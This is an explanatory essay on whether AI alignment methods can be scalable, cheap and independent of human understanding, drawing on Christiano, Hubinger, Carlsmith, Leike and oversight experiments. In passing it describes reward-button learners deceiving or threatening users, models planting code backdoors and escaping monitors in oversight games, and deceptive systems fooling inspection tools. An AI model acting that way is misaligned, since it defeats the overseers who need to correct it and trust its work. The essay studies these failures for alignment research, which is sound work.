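# Can an AI alignment method be scalable, cheap and independent of human understanding at once?

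## Three requirements for an alignment method

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their builders and users want. An alignment method is a way to train systems to do this or to check that they do. Some researchers want a method that keeps working as AI systems grow more capable, adds little to the cost of building and running them, and does not require people to understand what the systems do or how they do it. Whether one method can meet all three requirements is an open question.

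An example from Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who worked on alignment at OpenAI, shows why one might want the last property, independence from human understanding. An AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that no person can follow. If the people evaluating the proposal approve it, they rely on reasoning they could not check. If they always refuse what they cannot follow, they permanently give up a large class of designs, including the best ones. The same choice comes up earlier, during training, where approving the proposal means giving it a high score, which makes the system more likely to produce similar ones.

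### How a system learns from feedback

A modern AI system is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers first set a language model's parameters by training it to predict text. The model can then continue a text plausibly, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful or honest, so developers train it further on feedback.

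In the common form of this, people look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score $r$ that accounts for the picks. The usual formula is

$$P(\text{rater picks } A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that the rater picks A about 73% of the time. Developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' actual picks as likely as possible under these predictions. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm slightly adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

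Training from AI feedback replaces the human raters with a language model, which makes the comparisons according to principles written by people. This is faster and cheaper. In both versions, the picks and scores are the training signal, and the person or model that produces them is the overseer.

The score $r$ in the formula represents only which answer the overseer would pick, not whether that answer is good. Raters who cannot follow the accelerator argument will still pick an answer, perhaps for its tone or apparent thoroughness, and the system will learn to produce those qualities. An AI overseer might follow the physics better, but then somebody has to decide whether to believe it.

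### Scalability

Christiano set out the idea of scalability in *Scalable AI control*, a 2015 essay published on Arbital, a website that explained technical subjects. He wanted techniques that keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable, rather than ones that eventually break down or depend on a steady supply of new inventions.

AI systems can become more capable in many ways, so Christiano considered only simple and foreseeable kinds of progress, such as faster computers, better optimisation and richer classes of model. For systems that learn from feedback, he took this progress to its limit by imagining a system that always chooses the output with the highest reward, then asking whether the method still produces good behaviour. A method fails this test if it depends on the system being a mediocre optimiser.

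His simplest example of a method that fails is a button the user presses to reward a reinforcement learner when it delivers what they asked for. This works with a weak learner. But if the learner becomes a world-class party planner, the user can no longer tell a good plan from one that merely looks good, so the learner has to produce the plan that looks good. It is also rewarded for anything else that gets the button pressed, including deceiving or threatening the user.

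In another of Christiano's examples, the failure is less obvious. A network learns to drive by copying a human driver. Humans take hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, so the network learns to wait too, though it could respond sooner. However good the learning gets, the network never drives much better than a human, and systems that pursue the goal directly (don't crash, arrive quickly, give a smooth ride) outperform it. Christiano called this a failure of scalability as well, because he defined the control problem as the gap between how well AI can serve human values and how well it can serve other values. It seems clearer to count the slow driver as failing the requirement that a method be cheap. Scalability then means only that the method still works, and one can tell which of the two requirements a method fails.

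The definition allows some work at each step. In the Arbital essay, Christiano was happy with a technique that makes future systems 1% harder to deploy, or that takes a constant amount of effort to apply to a new problem. He objected to relying on insights nobody has had yet, or on extra work that is either unknown in size or large compared with AI research as a whole.

He also chose his assumptions to expose problems worth working on, not to forecast AI progress. A car engineer looking for safety features would likewise not start by assuming that next year's model will be safe. He assumed that reinforcement learning would stay dominant, which he called "plausible though unlikely", and that nobody would get better at designing rewards, which he thought implausible. His guess in 2015 was that doing nothing special would turn out fine for the AI progress that actually happens. So a method that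 fails the test has a weakness on some possible path of progress, which may or may not be the path the world is on.

### Alignment cost

Two years later, Christiano (2017) put efficiency alongside scalability in *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides with the same title as the essay. He calls any working AI a benchmark. The task is to build an "aligned analog", which must be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and must remain both as the benchmark's ingredients improve. Each possible benchmark is a separate problem. If nobody can build the analog, developers have a reason to skimp on alignment, and unaligned systems gain influence. The remaining problem is then legal and political, and its difficulty depends on how close the technical work came to building one.

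"Nearly as efficient" is loose. In the same year Christiano gave a sharper standard: the extra costs should be sublinear. That is, the fraction of resources that goes to alignment research and running overhead should shrink as systems become more powerful, and converge to zero. Write $R$ for the total resources behind a system and $C(R)$ for the part that alignment adds. The standard is then

$$\frac{C(R)}{R} \to 0 \quad \text{as } R \text{ grows.}$$

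A few made-up cost curves show what this does and does not demand.

- If $C = \sqrt{R}$, alignment takes 1% of a budget of 10,000 units and 0.1% of a budget of a million. This is what one would hope for.
- If $C = R^{0.9}$, the share also goes to zero, but it halves only when the budget grows about a thousandfold. At 10,000 units it is still about 40%.
- If $C = 0.01R$, the share stays at 1% for ever. The method fails, though it has exactly the overhead that Christiano had called great in 2015.

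So an expensive method can meet the limit while a cheap one fails it. Christiano's case for the limit is mostly about honesty. It is fairly easy to tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but very hard to tell how far an uncompetitive one will fall short. If a method forbids developers from using some technique, the restriction is obvious at once, but nobody knows how much less competitive it will make them in ten years, and it is tempting to guess low. He acknowledged that this standard, like his others, might be impossible to meet, but he saw a significant chance of meeting it or one only slightly weaker.

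An alignment method can make an AI system more expensive to train or less useful once trained. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separated these two problems in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), which judges each proposal on four criteria. A proposal meets the first, outer alignment, if people would like a system that really pursued the objective it was trained on. It meets the second, inner alignment, if training produces a system that does pursue that objective, rather than some other one that happened to score well. It meets the third, training competitiveness, if a team or group of teams with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. It meets the fourth, performance competitiveness, if the finished system can do the jobs that people want advanced AI for.

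The copying driver shows why the last two requirements need separate names. Training on recordings of a human driver may be affordable, but the resulting system is still too slow. By contrast, reinforcement learning in a rich environment that is hard to simulate may produce an excellent agent, but collecting its experience could cost far more than training a language model on text. Hubinger sensibly adds that the lower price of training on text is irrelevant if text alone cannot produce powerful systems. The comparison has to be with the best unaligned system that works.

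Hubinger's "reasonable lead" is also a much less demanding standard than a share that falls to zero. A developer a year ahead of everyone else can spend some months on alignment and remain in front. But whether a method meets this standard depends on how close the rivals are. Once they catch up, a developer that spends the same months on the same method falls behind.

### Opacity-tolerance

The requirement of opacity-tolerance comes from taking the accelerator case seriously, and neither Christiano nor Hubinger lists it. It covers two kinds of opacity that are easy to confuse. A system's internals are opaque when nobody can tell from its parameters and intermediate calculations what it is computing or aiming at, and its outputs are opaque when nobody can follow the full reasons for an answer, a plan or a piece of code.

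A method can tolerate one kind of opacity and not the other. Ordinary human feedback doesn't require raters to understand a model's internals, since they never look at its parameters, but it does require outputs they can judge.

In one proposal that Hubinger examines, developers train an agent in an environment that rewards honesty, cooperation and acceptance of correction. Before release, people examine it with transparency tools, which are meant to make a network's internal workings readable, and with test cases built to provoke bad behaviour. If such tools worked, someone could accept the accelerator design without following the physics, because they could tell that the system behind it was not trying to deceive anyone, though it could still be honestly wrong. People have to be able to read the system's internals, even if they can't understand its outputs. Hubinger thinks the inspection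 could plausibly catch a system that has picked up a stand-in for the intended goal, but is unlikely to catch a deceptive one that tries to fool the tools.

He points out that the need for inspection can keep a related proposal from being cheap. If training does not naturally produce models transparent enough to inspect, they may hardly ever pass the check.

People disagree about how much the internals matter. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, a list of deliberately unhedged theses, includes the claim that interpretability is "neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment". Others think the prospects for aligning systems smarter than humans are dim without something like a science of artificial minds. Even if the first view is right, a method that never looks inside the network still needs some way to tell a good accelerator design from a bad one.

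Opacity-tolerance still requires people to know what they asked for and how the checking procedure works. For example, a mathematician can accept a million-line proof without following it if she has read the statement of the theorem and trusts the small, well-tested program that verified every step.

### Where security fits

Alongside competitiveness and scalability, Christiano asked for security. He wanted an alignment method to work even in the least convenient world, as if nature were an adversary, and he wanted confidence in it to rest on argument and analysis as well as good test results. He thought it reasonable to hope that AI systems would never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while people keep physical control of the hardware and the training process. He did not expect the systems to perform well on every possible input.

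Security is best seen as part of whether an alignment method works, and it makes each of the three requirements harder to meet. A system that gets better at raising its score also gets better at finding flaws in the scoring, so a method for more capable systems has to withstand an adversary even if no human attacks it. If people cannot understand the system or its reasons, they cannot spot a rare and dangerous behaviour by inspection and have to rely on testing or proof. Searching for rare failures also takes computing and labour, which add to the cost of alignment.

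### Any two are easier than three

Suppose first that a method may require people to understand the output. A developer trains a system to find the factors of enormous numbers. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors and comparing the product with the original number. This takes almost no effort and stays valid however capable the system becomes, and nobody needs to understand how the network works inside. The check works because a person can see exactly why a right answer is right, but no comparable check exists for the accelerator.

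With unlimited money, one could build every accelerator an AI system proposes and score the designs on how the machines perform. Nobody would need to understand the physics, and the same measurements would apply to a more capable system. But each score would be very expensive and take years. The method could also fail, because a design might measure well and do harm later. A fully safe alternative is Christiano's joking suggestion to build a spreadsheet instead of the AI, which is safe at every level of AI progress but gives up everything the AI would have done.

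An alignment method can already be both cheap and independent of human understanding if it only has to work on weak systems. For example, an owner could let an AI run a company and reward it for profit. The accounts already record profit, and the owner doesn't need to understand the AI's decisions. This may work well enough while the AI is too limited to tamper with the accounts or to find ways of making profit that would horrify the owner, but it stops being safe at about the point where the AI becomes really useful.

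### Strict and relaxed versions

Each requirement has a strict form and weaker forms that might still be worth having.

| Requirement | Strict version | Relaxed version |
|---|---|---|
| Scalability | The same method keeps working under all foreseeable progress, up to a system that always finds the highest-scoring output. Adapting it takes at most a small or constant amount of work. | The method works up to a stated level of capability, for example that of systems able to help with the next round of alignment research. Further research is needed after that, but modest next to the research that makes AI more capable. |
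| Alignment cost | The share of resources that alignment takes falls towards zero, and the product matches the best unaligned system. | A developer with a reasonable lead can pay without losing the lead, and the product does the main jobs people want done. |
| Opacity-tolerance | No person needs to understand the internals or follow the reasons for any output. | People need some understanding, such as following small pieces of an argument, or reading enough of the internals to rule out deception. |

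Some researchers think the requirements in the strict column are too demanding. Christiano started with them because he saw no fundamental obstruction to meeting them, and he thought that if one exists, it would be good to know exactly what it is.

The relaxed versions are not independent, because a method that passes on relaxed scalability or relaxed opacity-tolerance can still fail on cost. If a method needs new research every time systems improve, someone has to pay for that research and perhaps wait for it, and Christiano warned that it is easy to be too optimistic about how much it will cost. If people must read small pieces of every argument, their hours add to the cost too.

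## Where a training signal can come from when people cannot judge the work

If nobody can tell whether the accelerator design is good, the score used to train the system has to come from something other than human judgement. The obvious candidate is another AI system that can follow the physics and that people have reason to trust. This suggests that an alignment method can do without human understanding only if people already have a trusted AI overseer. The full argument has five premises.

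1. Training a system on a task, or checking its work there, takes a signal that is right about the work most of the time.
2. On some valuable tasks people cannot supply the signal, because they cannot follow the reasons for the output.
3. Measured results cannot supply it for all of these tasks either.
4. On the tasks that remain, the signal therefore has to come from an AI overseer able to judge the work.
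5. People cannot check that overseer's judgements one by one, because they would then be judging the work themselves. They have to rely on them.

If all five are true, an opacity-tolerant method needs a trusted overseer, which must itself be trained. If people trained it, it is unclear why it should be reliable on work that people cannot judge. If another AI system trained it, the same doubt applies to that system, which leads to a regress.

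### Signals that need no AI overseer

Training on measured outcomes works very well in chess, where a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules settle who won. The method assumes that the measurement captures what people care about, that results arrive quickly and cheaply enough to repeat, and that the system cannot tamper with them. The accelerator fails the second assumption because its results are too slow and expensive. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that when a task takes months or needs expensive equipment, a developer may be able to run a few trials, but not enough to train on.

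Tests are a fast and cheap training signal for software, but a program can pass them and still be unsound. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked language models to hide a backdoor in a program, meaning a flaw that only a chosen input sets off. An attempt succeeded only if the program still passed its original tests, gave a wrong output on the chosen input and got past an AI auditor. Models sometimes succeeded, so a training signal based only on the tests would have rewarded those sabotaged programs.

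So premise 3 is true of some tasks. How many is an empirical question, and the answer changes as measurement and simulation get cheaper.

Generalisation from easier cases is a way around premise 1. Developers train a system on problems that people can judge and hope it behaves the same way on the rest. The hope is that the system has learned to give correct answers. It might instead have learned to give answers that raters accept, and since the two habits earn the same score on every case where the raters are right, the training signal cannot separate them. People do rely on this kind of generalisation with one another. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. For AI systems he thinks the same confidence would take a mature science of how trained behaviour carries over to new situations, which does not exist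 yet. (Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels is a version of the same bet.)

Carlsmith also points out that nobody knows which flaws in a signal lead to which kinds of bad behaviour. A system that earned rewards for cheating on tasks will not necessarily try to seize power. The accuracy that training needs is therefore unknown, which makes "most of the time" in premise 1 hard to define precisely.

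Another objection to premise 2 is that a person who cannot follow a thousand-step argument may still be able to judge any single step. This can produce a training signal only if the argument splits into steps a person can judge, every error is visible in at least one step, and someone checks enough steps to find it. At a minute per step, reading the whole argument takes nearly 17 hours, which is far too long for one training score. Developers can give the steps to AI systems, but then they need to know whether those systems judge them well. They can also read a random sample of steps, but this works much better for some kinds of error than for others.

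### What an overseer has to know

Premise 4 requires an overseer that can judge the work, and intelligence alone isn't enough for that. Suppose a model is learning to write short stories and its overseer rewards originality. The model takes a story from an obscure magazine and changes the names. Even an overseer that is a better writer and critic than the model might give the story full marks, because it has never seen the magazine. To rule out copying, the overseer would have to search everything the model might have read, whereas the model already has the source.

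Christiano and others call this the informed oversight problem. The overseer needs to know everything the overseen system knows that is relevant to the score. Backdoors pose the same problem, because the saboteur knows which input triggers the flaw, while the auditor has to find it among all possible inputs.

One remedy is to examine how the system arrived at its output. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation and expects developers to need more of it as outputs become harder to judge. But a person or an AI then has to read the system's internals or its written reasoning. If people do this, the method no longer works when the internals are opaque, and if an AI does it, people have to trust that AI.

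Another remedy is to choose an overseer that knows nearly everything the system knows, such as a copy of it. A copy would probably recognise the magazine story. But a developer who doubts the system has the same reasons to doubt the copy, and so has less independent reason to believe it than to believe an overseer that knows less.

### Chains of overseers

Carlsmith describes a compromise in which a developer oversees a new model with the most recent model it thinks it has aligned, which is only slightly less capable. The older model can make up some of the difference because judging work is often easier than producing it. The developer can also run many copies of it, give it more time or break the task into pieces. Once the new model has passed, it oversees the next. The chain starts with a model weak enough for people to check directly.

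Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how far this can go, especially if the capability gap grows. He asks whether a giant team of average online gig workers could figure out how to evaluate research in string theory. He also worries that developers might not notice when their overseers stop being good enough, and that training would then reward bad behaviour.

Even small failure rates add up over a chain. If each handover from one overseer to the next works with probability $p$, and the failures are independent, all $n$ handovers work with probability $p^n$. For ten handovers at 95% this is

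$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

If failures are independent, each of the ten handovers would need to work about 99.5% of the time to give a 95% chance that all ten work. This calculation also assumes that a later model never repairs an earlier failure. If all ten handovers instead share a single weakness, they succeed or fail together, so a 95% chance of success for each gives the whole chain a chance close to 95%. But then no model differs enough from the others to notice a failure.

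Engels and colleagues tried to estimate such probabilities from experiments. They set up four games between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and an opponent that tries to defeat oversight, which they call the Houdini. Different language models played both roles against each other, and the win rates gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess. A Guard rated $E_G$ beats a Houdini rated $E_H$ with probability

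$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}},$$

so a Guard 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

They then compared skill at each game with general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In their model, skill is flat while a system is too weak to play, rises in a straight line as general ability grows, and levels off once the system plays as well as the game allows. They used the fitted lines to project how well a chain of overseers would do if the first Guard were rated 400 points below the final Houdini in general ability.

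| Game | How the Guard wins | Effect of greater general ability | Projected success of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one hidden killer through discussion and votes | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after two models argue | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor flags the sabotaged program, or the sabotage does not work | Both roles improve, saboteurs much faster | 10.0% |
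| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Monitors improve, escaping AIs stay level | 9.4% |

These projections already use the best number of steps, and they get worse for larger gaps. A judge in Debate who guesses is right half the time, so Debate's much better figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others.

Splitting a large gap into steps helps up to a point. In a made-up game, skill rises one point for every point of general ability, a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability, and the target is 800 points above the first Guard. If the first Guard oversees the target directly, it is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. With one intermediate model, there are two even contests, and the Guards win both 25% of the time. Three intermediate models raise the chance of success to 33%. With seven, each contest is easier,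 but the Guards must win all eight, and the chance falls to 27%. If Houdinis have the advantage at equal ability, intermediate models appear not to help.

The slopes in these results are more informative than the percentages. In three of the four games, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did. The exception was Backdoor Code, where stronger saboteurs were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked. This is less worrying than it looks, because their working backdoors were no harder for auditors to spot.

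The percentages are much weaker evidence. Engels and colleagues fitted them from single contests and never ran a chain. The players were models such as GPT-4o, which are now far less capable than the best models, and the Houdinis misbehaved because a prompt told them to. The projection also assumes that one game settles whether a whole generation of models is trustworthy. A real overseer would see thousands of outputs, so it could miss many backdoors and still learn that the model plants them, though a single missed backdoor could do serious harm.

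### Overseers that make the same mistakes

Developers could also use several overseers, so that one catches what another misses. This helps less the more their errors overlap.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap. Raw agreement is misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure therefore compares the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy:

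$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A score of zero means no more agreement than chance, and one means complete agreement. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers to thousands of hard exam questions, without showing them the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, and this remained true after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

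Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. If the trend continues, a second overseer will add less protection when people depend on it most. But the data are correlations on multiple-choice questions, and the researchers say that to establish cause they would need a way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

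Other studies, using different measures, also find that models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they are accurate models or share a developer or base architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) finds an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, with stronger dependence among the accurate frontier models, including those from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge, and moving to the vendors' higher-tier models did not remove them. Neither 2026 paper repeats Goel and colleagues' measurement on newer systems, so they are stronger evidence that errors overlap than that the overlap keeps growing.

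A correlation of 0.21 between judges' errors matters a good deal. If two judges each err on 10% of cases, both err on 1% of cases when their errors are independent, and on about 2.9% when the correlation is 0.21. By the usual formula for averaging correlated quantities, ten such judges reduce random error about as well as three or four independent ones, and no number of them would do better than about five independent ones. Training a system on the panel's scores makes this worse, because it rewards the system for finding cases where the whole panel is wrong.

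### Trusting the check and not the checker

The main reply to the argument concerns premise 5. Someone who cannot judge a piece of work may still be able to run a test that bad work would probably fail. If so, neither the system that produced the work nor the one that vouches for it needs to be trustworthy.

Computer scientists have studied this idea since the 1980s as interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions that the prover cannot predict. A good procedure is complete, meaning it usually accepts a true claim from an honest prover, and sound, meaning it rarely accepts a false claim whatever the prover does.

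A standard illustration uses two balls and a woman who cannot tell red from green. A friend claims that one ball is red and the other green, but they look identical to her. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but otherwise he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Ten correct answers therefore give her strong evidence of a difference she cannot see, and she does not have to trust him.

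Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, apply the idea to a person who questions a language model. They call the goal verifiability without transparency, because the person never looks inside the model or reconstructs how it reached its answer. The person runs a series of checks, rejects the claim if one fails and accepts it after enough passes. The mathematics allows for mistakes on both sides and uses three numbers:

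- $q$ is the greatest chance that a false claim passes a check which the person carries out correctly.
- $c$ is the least chance that the person does carry out the check correctly.
- $a$ is the least chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer when the claim is true.

If these are the same for all $n$ checks, the two error bounds are

$$P(\text{accept a false claim}) \le \bigl(1 - c(1-q)\bigr)^n, \qquad P(\text{accept a true claim}) \ge (ac)^n.$$

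A check is guaranteed to help against a false claim only if the person does it properly and it then exposes the problem. The person does the check properly with probability at least $c$, and a properly done check exposes the problem with probability at least $1-q$. The bound on false claims holds even if the model has unlimited ability and adapts its answers to everything said so far.

Extra checks lower both bounds, because they make a false claim less likely to get through but also give a true claim more chances to fail by accident. If $ac$ is 0.95, a true claim has at least about a 60% chance of surviving ten checks, by the same calculation as for the ten handovers.

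The theorems assume these numbers, so whoever applies the method has to supply them. The claim must also be definitely true or false and must stay fixed during the review. The value of $q$ has to hold however the model answers, so it is not enough for an AI judge to be right on average. The value of $c$ has to hold even if the model gives accurate answers in a form designed to confuse. Nobody has measured whether people can perform such checks reliably enough. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which each person judged a single step of an argument. The judgements varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

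They also ran simulations in which a language model took the person's place. One model gave and defended an answer, and another accepted it, rejected it or challenged its weakest part. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder. The percentages measure how often the questioning model accepted an initial answer that the other model never changed.

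| Questions | Answering model and questioning model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 67% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 4% | 54% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 73% |

A third pairing on GPQA Diamond, of two Gemini models, produced only eight wrong answers, too few to conclude much from. In a further test on the same questions, Haiku accepted a wrong answer in 6% of runs when Sonnet was told to defend it. The rate was 9% when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

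The questioning models did not run prescribed checks with a known $q$, so these results do not test the theorems. They are more relevant to premise 4. Haiku was a useful overseer on the easier questions, but on the harder ones it accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest it may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

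### How far an error spreads

Random checks are more practical when a single error would make more of them fail. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a language model generates a conference schedule and a statement that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a given speaker's two sessions must not overlap, and checks a random sample of them against the original records.

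Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule violates one. A random check misses the violation with probability 19/20. To find it with 95% probability, the organiser needs enough checks that

$$\left(\tfrac{19}{20}\right)^n \le 0.05,$$

which takes 59 checks if she may draw the same requirement more than once. She would do better to check all 20 and be certain. In a larger example of theirs, with 100 requirements and an organiser who performs each check correctly 90% of the time, acceptance takes 332 passed checks. The guaranteed chance that a perfect schedule would survive that many is practically zero.

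Random checks do far better on the multiplication of large square matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a model claims that the product of $A$ and $B$ is $C$. If each matrix has 1,000 rows and columns, checking the claim by multiplying $A$ and $B$ in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds' test, from 1977, takes about three million. The verifier picks a random list $t$ of zeros and ones, computes $A(Bt)$ and $Ct$, and compares the results.

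If $C$ is wrong anywhere, the test catches it at least half the time. Let $D = AB - C$, so the two results agree only when $Dt$ is zero. If $D$ has a nonzero entry in column $k$, take any list $t$ and switch its $k$-th element between 0 and 1. This changes $Dt$, so at most one list in each such pair can give $Dt = 0$ and miss the error. Five independent tests therefore miss a wrong product at most 1 time in 32, and twenty miss it less than once in a million. The test doesn't require knowing which entry is wrong or how the model found the product.

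A single wrong entry in a matrix shows up in at least half of all possible tests, while a single conflict in a schedule affects only one requirement on the list. Many claims people want to check are more like the schedule. An argument for an accelerator can fail because of one bad step, even when the other steps look good.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study the same difficulty for long computations that sometimes require a human judgement, which they treat as correct by definition. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof with a single prover can efficiently check all such computations. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check every one. Chen and colleagues show that a verifier can efficiently check a computation if it is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a small fraction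 $\varepsilon$ of the judgements are wrong. Their most efficient protocol for this case assumes a prover with limited computing power, and the number of judgements the verifier needs grows as $1/\varepsilon$. If the result tolerates errors in 1% of a million judgements, the verifier needs about a hundred, up to a constant factor.

They think robustness is a natural assumption, since people make mistakes and a result that a few answers can change isn't very meaningful. They also suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps against random mistakes but doesn't make the schedule robust. If five people judge each of the 20 requirements, a dishonest model needs to misreport only three of the 100 answers to hide the conflict. Debate is another way to avoid the impossibility result. A second untrusted model looks for the error, but this assumes that the two models are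 evenly matched and that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

So premise 5 is false as a general claim. Where a task has a check with a known chance of exposing errors, people can use an untrusted system's work without understanding it. For the accelerator, such a check might show that a computer simulation of the design followed its program correctly. It would not show that the simulation matches the real machine, or rule out harmful effects that nobody thought to simulate. For those claims, a developer still needs measured outcomes, an overseer it can trust, or a way to turn them into claims it can check.

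## What oversight costs and how the cost grows

Building machines to test designs, running a second model as a judge and asking people to check samples impose different kinds of burden. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI when he wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, sorts the burdens of alignment into three taxes. A performance tax is the ability a model loses compared with an unaligned version. A development tax is what the developer spends on aligning the model, including researchers' time, payments to raters and computing for training. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one aligned enough to release.

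The computing needed to run the finished system has no separate heading because Leike uses it to measure lost performance. If an aligned model must attempt every task twice and keep the better answer to match the unaligned one, he calls that a 100% tax. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, he puts the tax at 40%, though by the same counting three extra attempts on a tenth of the tasks come to 30%. The conversion is useful because computing has a price, while nobody knows what three points on a benchmark are worth. It doesn't work for every loss, since a model that refuses a harmless question may refuse it on every attempt.

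Leike roughly guesses that InstructGPT, the 2022 version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The work took about nine months, but by the time he wrote, OpenAI could do it in three by reusing data and code. The first version did worse than GPT-3 on some question-answering and translation benchmarks, and OpenAI removed most of that loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the feedback training. For many users, the feedback training improved performance. Raters on average preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many.

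### Costs that stay fixed, keep pace or run ahead

How these costs change from one model to the next matters for scalability. Leike thought that most of InstructGPT's development cost did not depend on the model's size, which would make it nearly fixed. If a monitor reads every output and the developer enlarges it along with the system, its cost stays proportional to the system's. It grows faster than the system's if each judgement also takes longer as the work gets harder.

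If alignment adds a fixed cost, its share of the budget shrinks as the budget grows. If it takes a constant share, it fails Christiano's strict standard, though a developer can tolerate 1%. If its share keeps growing, it eventually becomes unaffordable, however small it is at first. For example, if alignment takes 1% of the budget today and its cost grows as $R^{1.2}$, where $R$ is the budget, its share quadruples each time the budget grows a thousandfold and is above 60% after three such increases.

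Costs can also compound across generations of AI systems. Leike supposes that developers use AI systems to align the next generation, and that this work would take 1% of the new system's budget if the systems doing it had no alignment tax. With a 1,000% tax it would take 11%, which may be bearable. But this assumes that the next generation's tax is not much higher than the current one's. A 10% penalty that compounds with each generation makes a system 2.6 times as expensive after ten generations.

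If one judgement costs $k$ times as much as a normal step of the system, and the developer judges a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the steps, oversight costs $\varepsilon k$ times as much as running the system. When harder work makes $k$ ten times larger, this ratio stays the same only if $\varepsilon$ becomes ten times smaller.

### Expensive judgements on a few cases

In *AI control on the cheap*, another of his Arbital essays, Christiano argued that $\varepsilon$ can be very small. He aimed for a modest additive overhead that doesn't depend on the problem's complexity or the AI's capability.

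His example is an agent that learns to choose the action its overseer would rate highest. The overseer might spend several hours evaluating a decision that the agent made in a minute, and might put hundreds of questions to AI assistants as powerful as the agent. But this happens only when the developer gathers training data. In normal operation the agent acts at once without consulting anyone, so oversight adds nothing to the running cost.

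For this to produce good behaviour, the overseer's score $A$ has to stand in for $V$, the value that people really care about. Christiano's condition is that for every action $a$ and any evidence $E$ available to the agent,

$$\mathbb{E}[A(a) \mid E] = \mathbb{E}[V(a) \mid E].$$

The overseer can make mistakes, as long as the agent cannot predict their direction. Meeting this condition is the informed oversight problem again, and Christiano hopes that an overseer with far more time and help than the agent will be better informed. The cost argument assumes such an overseer and concerns how often the developer has to use it.

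Suppose there is also a cheap reward $R$, such as the money the agent earns. The agent receives $R$ every time. On a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the trials the developer also obtains $A$ and adds a correction of $(A-R)/\varepsilon$. The average reward for an action is then

$$R + \varepsilon \cdot \frac{A-R}{\varepsilon} = A,$$

so on average the agent learns from the expensive judgement, although it usually receives only the cheap reward. The disadvantage is noise. The correction has a mean of $A-R$ and a mean square of $(A-R)^2/\varepsilon$, which gives it a variance of

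$$(A-R)^2\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1\right).$$

As an example, let $A$ and $R$ differ by 0.1 and let a judgement cost as much as 100 normal steps.

| | $\varepsilon$ = 1% | $\varepsilon$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost added to each step | 100% | 10% |
| Size of the correction when it comes | 10 | 100 |
| Added variance | 0.99 | 9.99 |
| Trials needed to average the noise down to 0.01 | 9,900 | 99,900 |
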